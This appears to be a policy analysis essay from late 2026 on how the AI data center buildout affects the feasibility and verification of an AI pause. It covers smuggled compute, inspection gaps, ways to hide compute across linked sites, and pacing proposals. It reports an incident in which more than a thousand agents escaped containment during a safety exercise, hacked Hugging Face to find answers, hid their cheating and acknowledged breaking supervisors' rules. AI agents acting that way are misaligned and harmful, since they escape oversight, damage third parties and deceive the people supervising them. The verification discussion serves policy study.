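A declaration is only useful if somebody can check that it is complete, and smuggling has already made that difficult. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's compute and about 3% of all AI compute sold worldwide by chip companies. A hidden project with 0.5% of the world's compute would have had less than a sixth of that amount.

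These chips got past export controls, not inspections, and many may be in ordinary data centers that China could declare. But the estimate shows why other countries couldn't check a Chinese declaration against Nvidia's legal sales. The low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100e, so a declaration could leave out several hundred thousand and still look plausible.

China would also have reason to doubt the United States. If the United States has 72% of the world's compute, it could hide 0.5% of the total by leaving out 0.7% of its own chips, while China would have to leave out 5% of its own. China would therefore need a much more precise check on American chips than the United States would need on Chinese ones.

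The same figures can be used to estimate how much work inspectors could miss inside declared sites. If they could miss 5% of the work done on Chinese chips, that work would equal 0.5% of the world's compute. It would be spread in small pieces across many buildings, so it would be more useful for experiments than for one large training run.

Baker and colleagues think governments might be able to establish retroactively where many existing chips are and who owns them. Secret military computing would probably be the hardest to account for. Harack expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, and governments might be nearly as reluctant to open a military data center to inspectors.

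### Better algorithms and linked sites

Because algorithms keep improving, a training run at a fixed compute limit achieves more each year. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep capabilities below a fixed level forever. They see it as a way to watch the most advanced systems long enough for people to prepare defenses before the same capabilities spread. MIRI's draft would instead slow algorithmic progress by restricting research.

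A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* worried that researchers would publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to two scale-dependent changes. This dependence makes it less likely that advanced AI will suddenly stop needing large data centers, but both figures describe past progress and may not apply to a new kind of algorithm.

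The first commenter wanted to stop such discoveries from spreading by placing Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone else pointed out that both governments would then know about the algorithm, and either could run it secretly on a small number of chips. Inspectors counting data centers would have little chance of noticing.

Inspectors would like to ignore small groups of chips, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that several linked groups could together carry out a large training run. Governments would then have to monitor smaller sites, and there are many more of those. Baker and colleagues reply that some methods, such as tracking chips from the factory and encouraging whistleblowers, would still work if a violator spread the training across many sites.

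### Seeing a violation and stopping it

Detecting a violation doesn't by itself stop it. Baker and colleagues leave enforcement to governments, and compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but mainly refers apparent violations to states and the UN Security Council. MIRI's draft distinguishes hidden violations, which its inspections are meant to find, from open ones, which they can't prevent. For example, a country could expel the inspectors and start training in data centers that everybody already knew about.

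Large data centers give other countries a target if one country violates a pause. They can cut off its supply of chips and spare parts, impose sanctions or, in the extreme, attack the sites. They can also resume their own AI development, which is a bad outcome but probably better for them than continuing to pause while a rival cheats. The threat of these responses may deter some violations, provided that it is credible and detection is likely.

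When the evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then conducting targeted investigations, and later demanding a temporary halt at the suspect site or imposing partial penalties. This would reduce the risk of responding harshly to a false alarm. But the process could easily take weeks, and Colossus 2 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 11 days.

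## Did the buildout of 2024 to 2026 make a pause more or less feasible?

The buildout made a full shutdown far more expensive than it would have been in early 2023. It affected a research halt much less, since companies could use the extra chips to serve customers. Support for slowing down also grew substantially over those years, mainly because of what AI models could do and only partly because of the data centers.

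| | Early 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute in use | Roughly 0.5 million H100e | Roughly 40 million H100e |
| Yearly capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | About $150 billion, much of it not for AI | $720 billion to $740 billion, mostly for AI |
| Share paid for with debt | Small | Perhaps a third |
| Monitoring tools | Almost none | Public tracking of sites with about 46% of AI compute; tools for checking what chips do are still in development |
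| US public opinion | Polls favor a pause, but it isn't an election issue | Polls favor a pause, and data centers lose 40 of 41 local votes |
| Governments | None plans a pause | President Trump rejects pacing; a few members of Congress propose a pause |
| AI companies | No leading developer agrees to pause | Several leaders endorse pacing; Anthropic delays one training run |

The 2023 compute figure is estimated backward from the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, assuming compute grew 3.3-fold each year. Because that growth rate is uncertain, the 2023 figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 million to 0.8 million H100e. The 2023 spending figure is the total from the four companies' 2022 accounts, which includes spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud servers.

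The pause that people proposed in 2023 failed when the stock of installed AI chips was much smaller, which suggests that installed chips are not the main obstacle to a pause. At the rental price used earlier for a full shutdown, all the AI chips running in early 2023 would have rented for about $8 billion a year, compared with $620 billion for the late 2026 stock. The proposed pause also didn't require switching those chips off.

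### From a six-month pause to pacing

Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, as Grech (2026) notes in *Dario Is Right*. Musk's companies later built Colossus 2.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized that letter, called for a ban on superintelligence instead. More than 50,000 people had signed the call by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Such a ban targets the end point of AI development and leaves open what companies may do before they reach it.

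In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt data center construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The main clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, covers the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects." If "upgrading" includes putting new chips into old buildings, the bill would come close to halting the supply of new AI compute in the United States. Otherwise, companies could keep adding compute at existing sites.

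AI companies themselves then began to discuss slowing down. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it, since competitors generally aren't allowed to agree to hold back their products.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier," followed on July 28. On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, including Amodei and two of his co-founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked for tools to use if a slowdown became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House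 officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But in its own statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI put the need "at some point in the future."

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further on September 3, when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty."

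The bill's ban could affect data centers even though the summary doesn't mention them. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might decide that some models already on sale meet that definition. Because the bill bans deployment as well as development, data centers would then have to stop running those models for customers. An ordinary research halt would let them continue.

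### Amodei's essays and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators about the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, so research could continue in existing data centers.

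Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk replied only, "Dario is right." In these replies, neither man committed to using fewer chips for research or building fewer data centers.

Grech reports that Trump rejected the idea, saying it would give China an advantage, and on September 14 called it a "sick conspiracy." At the end of the month he invited AI executives to the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms: the companies would press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. *Trump unveils voluntary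 AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Trump also supported building more data centers.

The US–China talks have been modest by comparison. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but it wouldn't limit how either country uses its chips.

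On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but said that Anthropic had started to slow down. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research. Amodei suggested that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

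These measures would probably gain little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A 14-day wait after every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait by about two months.

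By contrast, Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. All these estimates come from AI Futures Project, which favors compute limits, and they are very uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, slowing AI requires changing how companies use the chips they already have, and most widely supported proposals don't do that.

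| Proposal | What happens to existing data centers |
|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Companies can use them for anything except training models stronger than GPT-4 |
| Data center moratorium bill, March 2026 | They keep running; new projects stop |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; the letter asks for tools |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | The summary doesn't say; they couldn't run banned models |
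| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | They can keep training models, with waits before some uses |
| US–China hotline, September 2026 | Nothing |
| Larsen and Dean's cap, November 2026 | Research chips move to customers and safety work |

### Does each year of delay make a pause harder?

If the stock of chips grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, about 70% of it (1 − 1/3.3) is less than a year old. At a factor of 2.5, which may be closer to the current rate, the share is 60%. At these rates, a government that waits a year to impose a pause has to idle, reassign or monitor two and a half to three times as much compute. If Dean's forecast is right, the total will grow from about 40 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later.

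The cost of idling chips depends on their rental value as well as their number. Compute usually gets cheaper, so this cost should normally grow more slowly than the stock. But if the stock grew 2.5-fold in a year while rents rose by 30%, as they did in early 2026, a full shutdown would cost more than three times as much.

If a developer uses half its compute for research, moving that half to customers doubles their supply, whether the developer has one million chips or ten million. A larger fleet therefore doesn't necessarily make chips harder to reassign. The difficulty depends on whether customer demand has kept up with the number of chips, and on how much debt depends on income from renting them out.

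The buildout made monitoring easier by putting far more compute at each site inspectors visit. Colossus 2 alone has roughly three times as much compute as the whole world had in early 2023. But it also made monitoring harder, because the small share inspectors might miss is now much larger in absolute terms. Half a percent of the world's compute would be about 200,000 H100e in late 2026, compared with only about 2,500 in early 2023.

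Delay weakens a cap most when the cap is a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training run took about 2×10^25 FLOP. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier, that run would take 100 days on about 6,600 H100e, or about 11 hours on Colossus 2. In 2023, the open letter's limit, set at the level of GPT-4, could have been enforced by watching a small number of companies, but far more organizations could exceed it now.

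Better algorithms account for much of that difficulty. At the rate of software progress given earlier, matching GPT-4 in late 2026 would take about 150 H100e for 100 days, a reduction of more than 40-fold. Some of that reduction would have happened even if nobody had built another data center, but researchers would have found fewer improvements without the extra chips.

Fast growth can also help governments that start keeping records before they decide on a pause. Suppose they begin tracking every new AI chip at the start of 2027. If Dean's forecast holds, 60% of the stock will have a complete record after one year, and 84% after another year of 2.5-fold growth. If they start a year later, 100 million H100e will lack complete records instead of 40 million. So even someone who thinks a pause should wait has good reason to support tracking chips immediately.

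### Is a later pause more useful?

Amodei's main objection to the 2023 proposal was that nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception. He compares studying them for alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argues that today's models are an excellent source of evidence about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

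In the incident he cites most prominently, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Researchers can learn things from such a case that they couldn't have learned from GPT-4.

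This is a good argument against a long pause in 2023, but not for waiting longer now, because the better models and the evidence already exist. Amodei himself fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Waiting another year might produce even better models to study, but it would leave much less time to study them.

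Some preparation for a pause never depended on stronger models. Engineers could have developed network taps, and governments could have started registering chips, at any time since 2023. If they had started in 2023, a pause in 2027 would be much easier to verify.

People also disagree about how much time is enough. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than the US lead over China, so he wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

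For a plan that long, starting with stronger models to study helps less, and growth in the installed stock during the pause matters more.

### What the data centers did to the politics

Most of the change inside AI companies seems to come from capabilities and incidents. Amodei says he wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed how badly agents can behave. Neither reason is the number of data centers. The employees' letter likewise concerned "automated AI development."

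The buildout still contributed indirectly, because companies needed more compute to train and run those models. If chip production had stopped in early 2023, there would probably have been no swarm of a thousand capable agents in 2026, and demand for a pause would probably have been weaker. But the largest runs have used only a small part of the world's stock of AI chips, so a smaller buildout might have caused much the same alarm.

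Data centers had a more direct effect on voters. In July, Axios wrote that skeptics, academics and local data center opponents had once led the slowdown campaign, before scientists and founders at the leading companies took it up. Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also found common cause against data centers. Few other issues unite people so far apart politically, and a campaign to pause AI could draw on that alliance.

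It is less clear that the buildout changed how many people want a pause. Surveys in the spring of 2023, when few voters had a large AI data center nearby, already found more Americans in favor of a pause than against it. The buildout gave some voters a data center to vote against. This has made a halt to construction more feasible, at least locally, but it does much less to make a limit on training feasible, since most voters' reasons were local.

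The large contracts companies signed during the buildout could also have made them less willing to stop. Anthropic's shares had also been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei called a pause undesirable. But he regards the 2023 pause proposal as a mistake too, and Anthropic had little at stake in data centers then. His stated reasons are the benefits of AI, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first. The contracts probably aren't the source of his view, though they may have reinforced it.

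Trump's stated objection is also about China. People made the same objection in 2023, and it has persisted even though the American stock of chips is now much larger. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A one-year pause by the United States alone could therefore use up the entire lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and supports the three chip-control bills that Amodei backs as another way to slow China down.

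The November elections may affect American policy more than another year of construction will. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. A new Congress could require compute disclosures or chip tracking without ordering a pause, though Trump could veto either measure.
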